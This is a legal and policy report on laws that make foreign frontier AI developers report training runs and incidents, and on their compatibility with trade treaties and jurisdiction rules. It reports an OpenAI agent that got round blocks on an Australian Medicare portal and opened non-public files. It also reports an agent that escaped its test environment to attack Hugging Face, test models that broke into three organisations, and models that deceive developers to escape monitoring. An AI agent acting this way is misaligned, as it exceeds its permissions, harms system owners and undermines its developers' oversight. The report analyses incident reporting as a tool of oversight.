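# National reporting duties on foreign AI developers and their compatibility with treaties

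## What a reporting duty on a foreign AI developer is

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give a government, or the public, specified information about a firm, an AI model, a training run or an incident. Several governments have placed, or plan to place, such duties on frontier AI developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their laws usually identify these firms by their revenue or the computing power they use in training. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, so almost any other state that wants reports has to get them from foreign companies. Nearly every state has agreed in some treaty not to treat its trading partners' firms worse than its own. A law that makes a foreign developer file reports can break that promise, depending on how the law is written and what the state promised.

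### Why governments want reports from developers abroad

The developer is usually the first to know what a new model can do, and often the first to know that it has misbehaved. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) calls information about model capabilities critical for regulators and officials. Mythos is so good at hacking that Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their own software. A government that learns of such a model in advance can also repair some of its software.

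*From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists what developers should report, including information about their systems, for instance in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough), and information about safety and security incidents. It argues that lawmakers can write these requirements quite precisely, since the relevant categories are fairly clear and regulators routinely collect information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have companies notify the government before a frontier training run begins. That notice could later become a risk assessment, and eventually a request for advance approval, which regulators already require for rocket launches. The paper argues that the extra burden is small, because a company planning such an expensive run assesses the risks anyway. This is more convincing for a developer that deals with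 one government than for one that has to file a different form in each of thirty countries.

Much of the early practice was voluntary. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes how leading developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations, and how some promised British officials early access to models for safety research. An executive order by President Biden then required developers to tell the US government about training, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of tests in which experts attack a model to find its flaws. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

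A state with no frontier developer of its own cannot send inspectors into a foreign developer's offices, and its courts have little power over staff and servers in another country. Yet the models reach its residents over the internet and can also reach the state's own computers.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps without supervision, was looking up public spending on medicines for an internal test. It ran into blocks on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance programme, got round them and opened non-public files. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the company discovered this during a review in August. It wrote to the agency on 10 September, using a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency took another five days to alert the national cyber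 security centre. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to checking the facts.

The case is weak evidence of harm, but much better evidence that a developer can hold information about an incident that the government lacks. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the portal held aggregate statistics, that OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and that the prime minister later described the direct effects as minor. Australia's security agencies had not noticed the intrusion. Even after OpenAI's email, ministers were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until officials had a technical briefing with the company, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*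 (2026). OpenAI had not been obliged to send the email. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that notifying was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI had already conceded, in a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by its models.

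Voluntary sharing does not always give governments access to new models. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the European Commission spent weeks in the spring trying without success to get access to Mythos, while OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model with EU authorities. In September, after months of talks, the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing one version, Mythos 5, but it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release either. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute, according to a Financial Times story that TNW relayed in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute had tested OpenAI's latest model only days earlier, so one refusal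 may not mean much. A developer's home government can also limit access. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and a widely available sister model for a time in 2026, as GovAI notes in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*.

A government can take a firmer tone in such conversations when it has legal power. A Commission spokesperson said in May that once the EU's AI Office had its enforcement powers, from August, it would ensure it got access to Mythos if it needed it, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Access for testing is a larger demand than a report, which is only the developer's own account. A government that cannot inspect the developer has few ways to check that account.

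### Three ways to write the duty

The bluntest design is a foreign-only duty, whose text binds foreign firms but not domestic ones. A legislature might defend it by arguing that the state can already inspect, summon or search companies on its own territory and needs special rules only for those it cannot reach. It might also adopt the same text simply to spare its own industry the paperwork.

A neutral duty binds every developer above some threshold, wherever it is based. Australia's government plans to introduce a bill of this kind in 2027. *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, an iTnews article, quotes the plan to impose safety obligations, including rapid disclosure of incidents, on "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia". The EU's AI Act also covers developers outside the Union when they place a model on its market, as CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out.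 But a neutral duty can still fall almost wholly on foreign developers. If no domestic company trains models large enough to cross the threshold, every report comes from abroad. A legislator who knows the few firms involved can also set the threshold just high enough to exclude the largest domestic firm, without the wording revealing that purpose.

The remaining design puts the duty on a domestic firm that does business with the foreign developer, instead of on the developer itself. The most developed example is a cloud computing rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024 and has not made final. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained its concern that foreign attackers can rent American computing power, do damage and move quickly to another provider, and might in future use rented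 machines to train models that help with their attacks.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would require a US cloud provider to tell the department within 15 days when it knows a foreign person is using its machines to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. The report would have to include the names of the customer and its ultimate owner, addresses, means of payment, the estimated number of computing operations in the training run, its planned start and end dates, and security practices, including any theft of model weights in the past four years. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have to report to their US supplier, which would have to pass the reports on and cut off any reseller that persistently fails to comply. These duties would not apply to an account if the customer and all its owners are US persons.

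Because the company that files is American, the US government can enforce the rule without power over anyone abroad, which is a large practical advantage. But the government learns only about activity that passes through American providers, so it misses a developer with its own data centre in another country. When the department consulted on an earlier stage of the rules, some respondents doubted that identity checks would stop skilled attackers, and some warned that restrictions on foreign accounts would drive customers to non-American providers. A state could put a similar duty on users, for example by requiring hospitals to report failures of the foreign models they rely on.

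### The example law

Real statutes mix these designs and come with dozens of qualifications, so it helps to have a simple invented one to test. The example law has the following terms:

- It applies to any developer with its headquarters abroad that trains models using more than 10^26 computing operations.
- Such a developer must report its large training runs to the government.
- It must also report serious incidents within 15 days.
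- A developer that does not comply may not serve customers in the state.
- Developers with their headquarters in the state are exempt, whatever the size of their models.

This is the clearest kind of foreign-only duty, because its text openly treats foreign developers differently. The threshold of 10^26 operations and the 15-day deadline are both ordinary. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes a short-lived US export rule of January 2025 that used the same threshold for model weights. The 15-day deadline is fairly relaxed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, found deadlines that start at 72 hours and others that vary with the severity of the incident.

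The 15 days in the example law run from the day the developer finds out about the incident, because a deadline counted from the incident itself could expire before the developer knew of it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's time would have expired on 3 July, weeks before the company knew that anything had happened. Counted from discovery, OpenAI's email of 10 September would have been late if the company found out before 26 August, and on time otherwise. Someone would also have to decide whether an intrusion into a portal of aggregate statistics is "serious".

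The condition about customers matters more because it gives the state leverage: a developer that wants to sell in the country has to file. But the Medicare agent was running an internal test for OpenAI's researchers, not serving an Australian customer. The example law would still require a report of the incident, though its penalty would have force only because the company also sells in the country. A developer with no customers there would owe the same report if its agents broke into the same portal, but it would have no market to lose by not filing.

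The location of a developer's headquarters is a crude test of whether it is foreign. A local company that moves its head office abroad becomes subject to the duty even if its staff and models stay the same, while a foreign-owned developer based in the state is not covered. The US cloud proposal therefore takes a customer's owners into account, though this requires much more checking.

### The treaty terms

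*National treatment* is the treaty duty to treat foreign goods, services, suppliers or investors no less favourably than comparable domestic ones. The natural comparison under the example law is between a foreign developer and a domestic one that trains models of the same size, and only the foreign developer has to file reports.

*Most-favoured-nation treatment* is the duty to treat businesses from one foreign country no less favourably than comparable businesses from any other. *Basic principles of the WTO*, a factsheet from the Swiss economics ministry (SECO), notes an important exception for free trade agreements and customs unions that meet certain conditions. The example law appears to comply with this duty because it treats all foreigners alike. It might not if the legislature exempted developers from friendly countries.

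A measure involves *discrimination in law* if its text treats foreigners worse, and *discrimination in effect* if its text is neutral but burdens foreigners more. The example law discriminates in law because it exempts domestic developers. If the exemption were removed and the law applied to everyone, in a country with no large developer of its own, only a complaint of discrimination in effect would remain.

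*Treaty override* occurs when a state applies a national law that conflicts with a treaty binding that state. The state breaches its obligations to its treaty partners even if its own courts treat the law as valid.

Which of these duties applies, and to whom, depends on the treaty. The agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have the widest membership, and the central one for AI is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) treats the development of AI as, at its core, a computer service. This matters because a member owes national treatment under the GATS only in the sectors listed in its schedule of commitments. Of 141 schedules, 84 contain some commitment on computer services and 53 cover the whole sector. The example law might therefore breach the national treatment duty in a state that has listed computer services, but not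 in one that hasn't.

Free trade agreements commit two or more states to go further than WTO rules require, and the newer ones often have chapters on digital trade. Investment treaties protect companies from one state that invest in another, for example by setting up a subsidiary or a data centre. Many of them let the company bring a claim directly against the host state through investor-state arbitration, whereas only governments can bring a case at the WTO. Tax treaties settle which of two states may tax what. They are relevant to AI reporting duties because they commonly contain a non-discrimination clause, and because tax authorities have long experience of demanding information about people and accounts abroad.

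The example law and these treaties raise several questions that people often conflate in public debate. The first is whether the state has the power to regulate a company whose offices, staff and computers are all abroad. The second is whether exempting domestic developers is discriminatory. A state may well have the power to regulate and still discriminate when using it, so the exemption has to be tested separately under each applicable treaty. The third is whether the state can justify any discrimination, since trade agreements contain exceptions for aims such as public health, privacy and national security. If it cannot, the statute and the treaty conflict, and the remaining questions are which prevails in domestic law and what the state owes other countries.

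How other governments respond is a question of evidence more than of law. Aaronson (2025) warned in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that AI rules which favour local firms, even unintentionally, could breach trade rules and over time reduce trust among nations. If that is right, the example law could undermine itself, because a state that cannot inspect a foreign developer may need the developer's home government to help check whether the reports are true.

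## AI reporting duties and how they treat foreign developers

The main AI laws in force distinguish less sharply between foreign and domestic developers than the example law does. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act apply most of their duties to both. The only extra duty each places on foreign developers is to appoint a local representative, a person or firm in the territory that deals with the regulator on the developer's behalf. In the United States, officials have proposed or discussed two reporting duties that concern only foreign customers or foreign models, but neither has become law. California's frontier law and a draft federal bill instead cover developers based on computing power and revenue.

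| Law or plan | Who reports | What, to whom and by when | Sanction | Status | Element for foreigners only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Notice of the largest models, to the Commission, within two weeks; serious incidents, immediately; other documents on request | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Representative in the EU |
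| Korea's AI Basic Act | AI businesses whose systems may affect users in Korea | Results of risk management for the largest systems, to the science ministry | Up to KRW 30 million | In force since 22 January 2026; fines mostly deferred | Representative in Korea, above any of three thresholds |
| US cloud proposal | US cloud providers | Foreign customers' large training runs, to the Department of Commerce, within 15 days | Suppliers must cut off resellers that persistently fail to comply | Proposed in January 2024, not final | Covers only foreign customers |
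| US disclosure plan | US companies that use Chinese models | The fact that they use them, on their own websites | None announced | Under discussion | Covers only Chinese models |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents, to the state, within 15 days of discovery | Up to $1 million per violation | Enacted in 2025 | None |
| Great American AI Act | Developers of such models with revenue above $50 million | Critical safety incidents, to a federal centre, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Up to $1 million per day | Discussion draft of 2026 | None apparent |

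### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act calls a developer that puts a model on the EU market a provider, and a provider's duties depend mainly on how much computing power was used to train the model. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Its provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning that its failure or misuse could do harm on a large scale. The provider must then also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers.

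The choice of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the example law, affects who has to report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. It treats France as a borderline case because of Mistral AI, whose models took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to outside estimates. On those estimates, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered only foreign developers as of July 2026, when the data were compiled, while 10^25 can also cover European ones. The Commission is reviewing the threshold. If it rises tenfold, the text will be as neutral as before, but on the same estimates every notice would come from abroad, making it easier to claim discrimination in effect.

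Under the European Commission's online copy of *Article 52*, providers must give notice within two weeks of the day the model meets the threshold or the day it becomes known that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so a notice can fall due before training has finished. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative, even if the provider never sent a notice. A provider that disagrees with such a classification must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons. Classified models are named on a public list.

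Providers report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They use an online platform called EU SEND, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a story from the German news agency dpa, describes a duty to report immediately. That sounds stricter than the example law's 15-day deadline, but it leaves more room for argument about when a report was due. OpenAI explained its delay in the Medicare case by saying it was checking the facts, and a developer could give the same explanation here.

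Only the duty to appoint a representative depends on where the developer is established. Article 54 of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reproduces online in its 2024 wording, applies to providers from outside the EU. Before such a provider puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, it must give a written mandate to a representative inside the Union. The representative has several tasks:

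- It checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties.
- It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years.
- It gives the AI Office information on a reasoned request, and the office may write to it instead of the provider.
- It must resign if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, and must immediately tell the AI Office why.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights need no representative unless the model poses systemic risk. This exempts the developers of many smaller Chinese models but not those of the largest ones.

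For a big American developer, appointing a representative is a small burden, since Article 54 does not stop it from choosing its own European subsidiary. The representative's duty to resign and explain why is a larger difference in treatment. A foreign developer that hires an independent firm has a representative who must tell the regulator about suspected breaches, while a European developer does not. A subsidiary would have the same legal duty but is much less likely to report its parent.

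### The first EU information requests

These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page of Commission guidance, describes technical dialogues with developers as the Commission's first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

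One of those powers is a formal request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis, purpose, the information required, a deadline and the possible fines. The provider or its representative must then answer. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that ignores the request, or answers wrongly or incompletely, risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the percentage applies to sales everywhere, a developer with few European customers could still face a large fine.

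Before imposing the fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, and the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives the provider at least 21 days to respond in writing. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The same regulation also covers the Commission's power to evaluate models, which goes well beyond reporting. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it, including every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It may also tell the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The Commission could then check a developer's reports against the model itself, which most governments cannot do. Developers guard their weights closely, so they would probably strongly resist a demand for them.

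The Commission sent the first information requests in late August 2026, less than four weeks after its powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on 26 August. On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests. It would not name the companies or the countries where they were established, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

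In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told dpa and other agencies that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes her as saying that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. Mondaq puts the copyright group alone at more than 30. Virkkunen's numbers fit the Commission's total better, and she is responsible for the policy.

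The safety questions concerned security, outside evaluation, and how developers monitor their models after release. The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks. These criteria are neutral, and Borak reports recipients in Europe as well as the United States and Asia. So the evidence does not suggest that the Commission singled out foreign companies. But without the recipients' names, outsiders cannot tell how many, if any, of the roughly ten safety requests went to European companies.

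In July, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, reports that the AI Office sent its requests to the two companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents.

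The Act's duties will probably be difficult to apply to these incidents, because the duties concern models on the EU market and the incidents happened during testing. If the developer has not yet released the model in Europe, it can argue that it owes no report. The Commission might answer that the developer has other models on the market, and that how it secures its tests is relevant to the risks of those models too. The Medicare agent was also running an internal test, so a law that depends on market release could miss the kind of incident that has worried governments most.

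### Korea's AI Basic Act

Korea's law, in force since 22 January 2026, applies a broader test to foreign companies. It covers those whose AI systems may affect users in Korea, as Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. It could therefore apply to a developer that has not launched a product for the Korean market. The Medicare incident would still be a doubtful case, because a government agency probably does not count as a user of an AI agent that breaks into its portal.

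Most of South Korea's AI Basic Act deals with matters other than frontier models, such as requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and to label realistic artificial images. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, by the International Trade Administration, a US agency that helps American exporters, also describes separate duties for systems the law calls large-scale advanced AI. The criteria include training with more than 10^26 operations, the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The business responsible must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. This submission is an account of how the developer manages risk, not advance notice of a training run.

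Article 36 of the Act requires some foreign businesses to appoint a domestic representative. It applies to those that have no address or office in Korea and meet any one of three thresholds:

- total revenue of at least KRW 1 trillion (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least KRW 10 billion (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- at least one million daily users in Korea, on average over the last three months of the year.

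A smaller company may also need a representative if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order to suspend or correct something.

These conditions are easier on small foreign firms than the EU's rule, which has no size threshold. They make little difference to frontier developers, whose revenue is far above the limits. The office condition matters more for discrimination, because the duty depends on presence in Korea and a foreign developer can escape it by opening an office in Seoul. Under the example law, an office would not be enough, because the duty ends only if the developer moves its headquarters. The Korean rule therefore has a more obvious practical reason, which is that the ministry needs someone it can reach. It still places a burden on companies serving Korea from abroad that companies already in the country do not bear.

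Korea's maximum fine is small, at KRW 30 million (roughly $20,000). Under the EU's 3% rule, a company at the first threshold, with revenue of KRW 1 trillion, could face a fine of about KRW 30 billion, a thousand times as much. No frontier developer would change its behaviour to avoid the Korean fine alone. An order to suspend or correct a service is a more credible threat because it can affect sales.

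The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year. According to the International Trade Administration, the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines, except in serious cases such as loss of life or human rights violations. The ministry calls its approach "minimum regulation" and runs a help desk for companies. Because enforcement is mostly deferred, there is almost no evidence yet of how Korea will treat foreign developers that do not comply.

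### American plans aimed at foreigners

The US cloud proposal of January 2024 was closer to the example law than anything in the EU or Korean statutes, because it covered only training by or for foreigners. It would not have required a report if a domestic developer had rented the same machines for an identical training run.

The proposal's examples, in the text that AGORA reproduces, show how broad the duty would have been. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer, partly through credits for its own cloud service. The company would have to report if it had reason to believe that the developer would use the credits to train a model covered by the rule. In another, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign customer, and the project grows. The company would have to report once it had reason to believe that the model would meet the technical conditions.

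The department left those conditions out of the proposal and planned to publish them later in interpretive rules. This would have let it move the threshold as technology changed, but companies commenting on the proposal could not know how many training runs it would cover.

Reports from foreign resellers would have taken longer to arrive, because the US supplier would have had up to 30 days from the transaction to pass them on. The department could then have asked for more information, which would have been due within 15 days.

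A separate part of the proposal would have let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or forbid cloud accounts for customers in particular countries. Before doing so, the Secretary would have considered how much malicious activity came from the country, whether it had a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States (an agreement to help with each other's criminal investigations), and how well its officials had cooperated. Unlike the example law, this would have treated some foreign countries differently from others, raising a question of most-favoured-nation treatment as well as national treatment.

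The proposal's legal basis has weakened. The department wrote it to carry out two executive orders, and one of them, the Biden order on AI, has since been revoked. Cloud companies do not have to report under the proposal unless it becomes final.

A newer plan would target Chinese models but require no reporting from their developers. Officials have discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a November 2026 Reuters story in The Straits Times. Airbnb, for instance, runs its customer service agent on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The aim is to discourage such use by embarrassing the companies, without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. Three people described the plan to Reuters, but it was unclear whether it was gaining support or would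 become a formal rule.

A public label on Chinese models would differ from the other duties in its purpose as well as its target. The EU and Korea ask for information that a regulator can use to judge risks, whereas a label would give the government little information about what the models can do and would work mainly by making customers wary. That makes it harder to defend as a safety measure, although its supporters have a different security concern, which is that American companies will come to depend on Chinese AI.

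The plan would also need to define what counts as a Chinese model. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can build on. Anysphere, an American company, built its coding model Composer 2 on a version of Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Officials would have to decide whether a company using Composer 2 should disclose it, even though the company bought it from an American firm. This matters in practice because the three models that customers used most in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese.

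### California's law and the federal draft

American legislators have also written reporting duties that apply regardless of a developer's origin. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use much the same definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three in June 2026, when the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 but the governor had not signed it. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovery, while the other two texts require a report within 72 hours. California's fines go up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. The New York and Illinois texts would also have large developers keep up-to-date filings on who owns them, so officials there could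 see whether a developer is foreign-owned.

The draft Great American AI Act, which one Republican and one Democratic member of Congress published in 2026, would bring much of this into federal law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 15 days. The deadline would be 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Before or when they release a new frontier model, developers would also have to publish a report on its intended uses and risks.

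Developers with revenue above $500 million would also have to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed auditor to check that they follow it. The auditor would need access to internal material and would report to the federal centre. This would be the most intrusive requirement for a foreign company, because an auditor with an American licence would see documents that the company's home government might consider sensitive.

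The summary does not mention where a developer must be based. A Chinese or Canadian company that met the revenue and computing tests would presumably have to report like an American one, at least if it served American customers. But a court might want a clearer sign from Congress before applying the duties to conduct abroad.

The draft would also suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years. If a court interpreted the federal duties as applying only domestically, foreign developers would have fewer duties than American ones, which is the reverse of the example law. The draft would exclude China from coalitions on technical standards unless the US Trade Representative certifies that China complies with WTO rules. This is the only passage in the summary that treats a country differently by name.

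Definitions of an incident vary almost as much as deadlines. The state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, but they also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the federal draft drops the requirement of actual harm and leaves out deception. A model that deceived its developer but hurt nobody might therefore be reportable in California but not under the draft. The Medicare intrusion caused no known injury or damage, so it would be hard to fit into the state definitions unless the agent had deceived OpenAI.

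Gomez and colleagues reached a similar result in an earlier comparison of California's law with the AI Act. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, the two laws define harm so differently that California's main categories have no direct European counterpart. Neither law has a duty to report near misses, or a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. A foreign developer therefore cannot send the same report everywhere. It has to classify each incident again under each law, which a domestic developer selling only at home does not have to do.

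### China and other states

China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including those from abroad. A service that can shape public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other bodies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. This resembles the penalty in the example law, since the developer loses its customers in the country. The filing duty also applies to Chinese companies.

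Elsewhere, binding duties on model developers are rare. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and the rest were in guidance, strategies, proposals and similar documents. Outside the EU, none of the twenty requires developers to evaluate their models. Duties to report incidents usually fall on companies that use AI and were already supervised for another reason. For example, a general duty to report computer failures might require a bank to report a problem with a foreign model, but not require the developer to report it. This pattern may not last, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI suppliers.

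Researchers disagree about how likely states without such a law are to benefit from the EU's. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph that a developer can sell the same model everywhere while giving full documentation only to Europe, because varying paperwork between markets costs little. Iradukunda expects the EU to have more influence, because its code of practice for general-purpose models requires safety measures in the model itself. Making a separate version for each market would be expensive, so the developers that sign the code will probably apply those measures worldwide.

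Making a model safer benefits people wherever they use it, but the developer decides who receives reports on that model unless the law specifies the recipients. The information companies send to the AI Office through EU SEND is confidential, so officials in Australia or Kenya, for example, do not automatically have access to it. To get the same information, they need their own reporting duty or an arrangement for the European Commission to share what it receives.

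## When a state may regulate a developer abroad

A state that wants reports from a foreign developer needs the power to make a rule requiring them and the power to enforce that rule if the developer ignores it. International law limits enforcement abroad more strictly than rule-making. A government may therefore be entitled to a report about a training run on another continent but have no right to send an inspector there to check it. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, describes a third power, to decide cases in court, but usually a regulator demands the report and courts become involved later.

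### The Lotus judgment

The best-known case on these powers arose from a collision on the high seas on 2 August 1926, when the French steamer Lotus cut the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt in two and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France objected, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

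In the Lotus case, France argued that Turkey had to name a rule of international law that authorised its prosecution of Demons, a French ship's officer. Turkey replied that it needed no such rule as long as none forbade the prosecution. In 1927 the court sided with Turkey, holding that states have wide discretion to apply their laws to people, property and acts abroad, except where a specific rule prohibits this. But it also held that a state may not enforce its laws or otherwise exercise its power "in any form" on another state's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it, so Turkey could arrest Demons only because he had come ashore there.

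Lawyers have argued about the first half of this ruling ever since. Judge Loder, dissenting, thought that a state infringes another's sovereignty if it applies its criminal law to what a foreigner does on the other's territory. Serdy (2026) defends the judgment but admits that doing so feels almost socially unacceptable among international lawyers. Serdy separates the broad principle, that whatever international law does not prohibit is permitted, from a narrower rule that was enough to decide the case. Under that rule, Turkey could prosecute because the deaths, an essential part of the offence, took place on a Turkish ship. Later treaties reversed the result for collisions, but in 2020 an arbitral tribunal found that India and Italy shared jurisdiction over an incident in which two Indian fishermen were shot from an Italian ship.

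Modern textbooks list the situations in which a state may regulate, rather than presuming that it is free to do so. The latest Restatement, an influential American summary of the law, requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. The two approaches usually give the same answer, because a state that regulates a developer can usually point to some connection. They differ for a developer that trains elsewhere, sells nothing in the state and has harmed nobody there. The broad reading of Lotus would require the developer's government to find a rule that forbids the duty, while the modern view requires the regulating state to justify it. A legislature that wants its law to hold up in a dispute should plan for the modern view.

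### Connections that can support a reporting duty

The table shows how far each connection supports a duty to report. Conditions on market access use the territorial basis, but they have their own row because AI laws rely on them heavily.

| Basis | Training wholly abroad, before release | Model offered in the state | Model never offered in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | No | Yes, for the local offer | No |
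| Nationality | Only for the state's own companies | Only for the state's own companies | Only for the state's own companies |
| Effects | Weak | Yes, for substantial local harm | Yes, for substantial local harm |
| Protection of the state | Only for hostile projects | Only for hostile projects | Only for hostile projects |
| Market access | Arguable, if the model is meant for the local market | Yes | Doubtful |

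**Territory.** A state can regulate conduct that takes place wholly or in substantial part on its territory, according to the 1987 *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*. That includes a training run in a local data centre, whoever owns the developer, and the sale of access to local customers. Some territorial links are too weak to justify regulation. Ryngaert doubts, for instance, that the United States has a genuine connection to a foreign transaction just because an American bank clears the dollars. Training data that happened to pass through a local server would be a similarly weak link.

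Under the nationality principle, a state may also regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies. This gives the United States and China the strongest claim to reports from most frontier developers. Other states can use the principle only on their own companies, including those that do business with foreign developers. The US cloud proposal would have used it this way. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reads the proposed duty as covering a foreign customer's training even outside the United States, as long as the provider was American.

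Under the effects principle in the 1987 Restatement, a state may regulate foreign conduct that has, or is intended to have, a substantial effect in its territory. This is the natural basis for requiring incident reports. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, the effect was in Australia, so Australia could have required a report even if OpenAI had no Australian customers. OpenAI might have disputed that the effect was substantial, but that is easier to show for an intrusion into a government system than for a chatbot's wrong answer.

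Domestic effects are a weak basis for requiring foreign developers to report on training. A routine training run has no effect in another country until somebody uses the model or it gets out of control, and the developer intends no harm. The newer Restatement's rule, which H2O's *Territorial Principle* quotes, mentions only conduct that has a substantial effect. A government could argue that the risk from a sufficiently dangerous model is itself an effect, but this would extend the principle well beyond actual damage such as the sinking of a ship.

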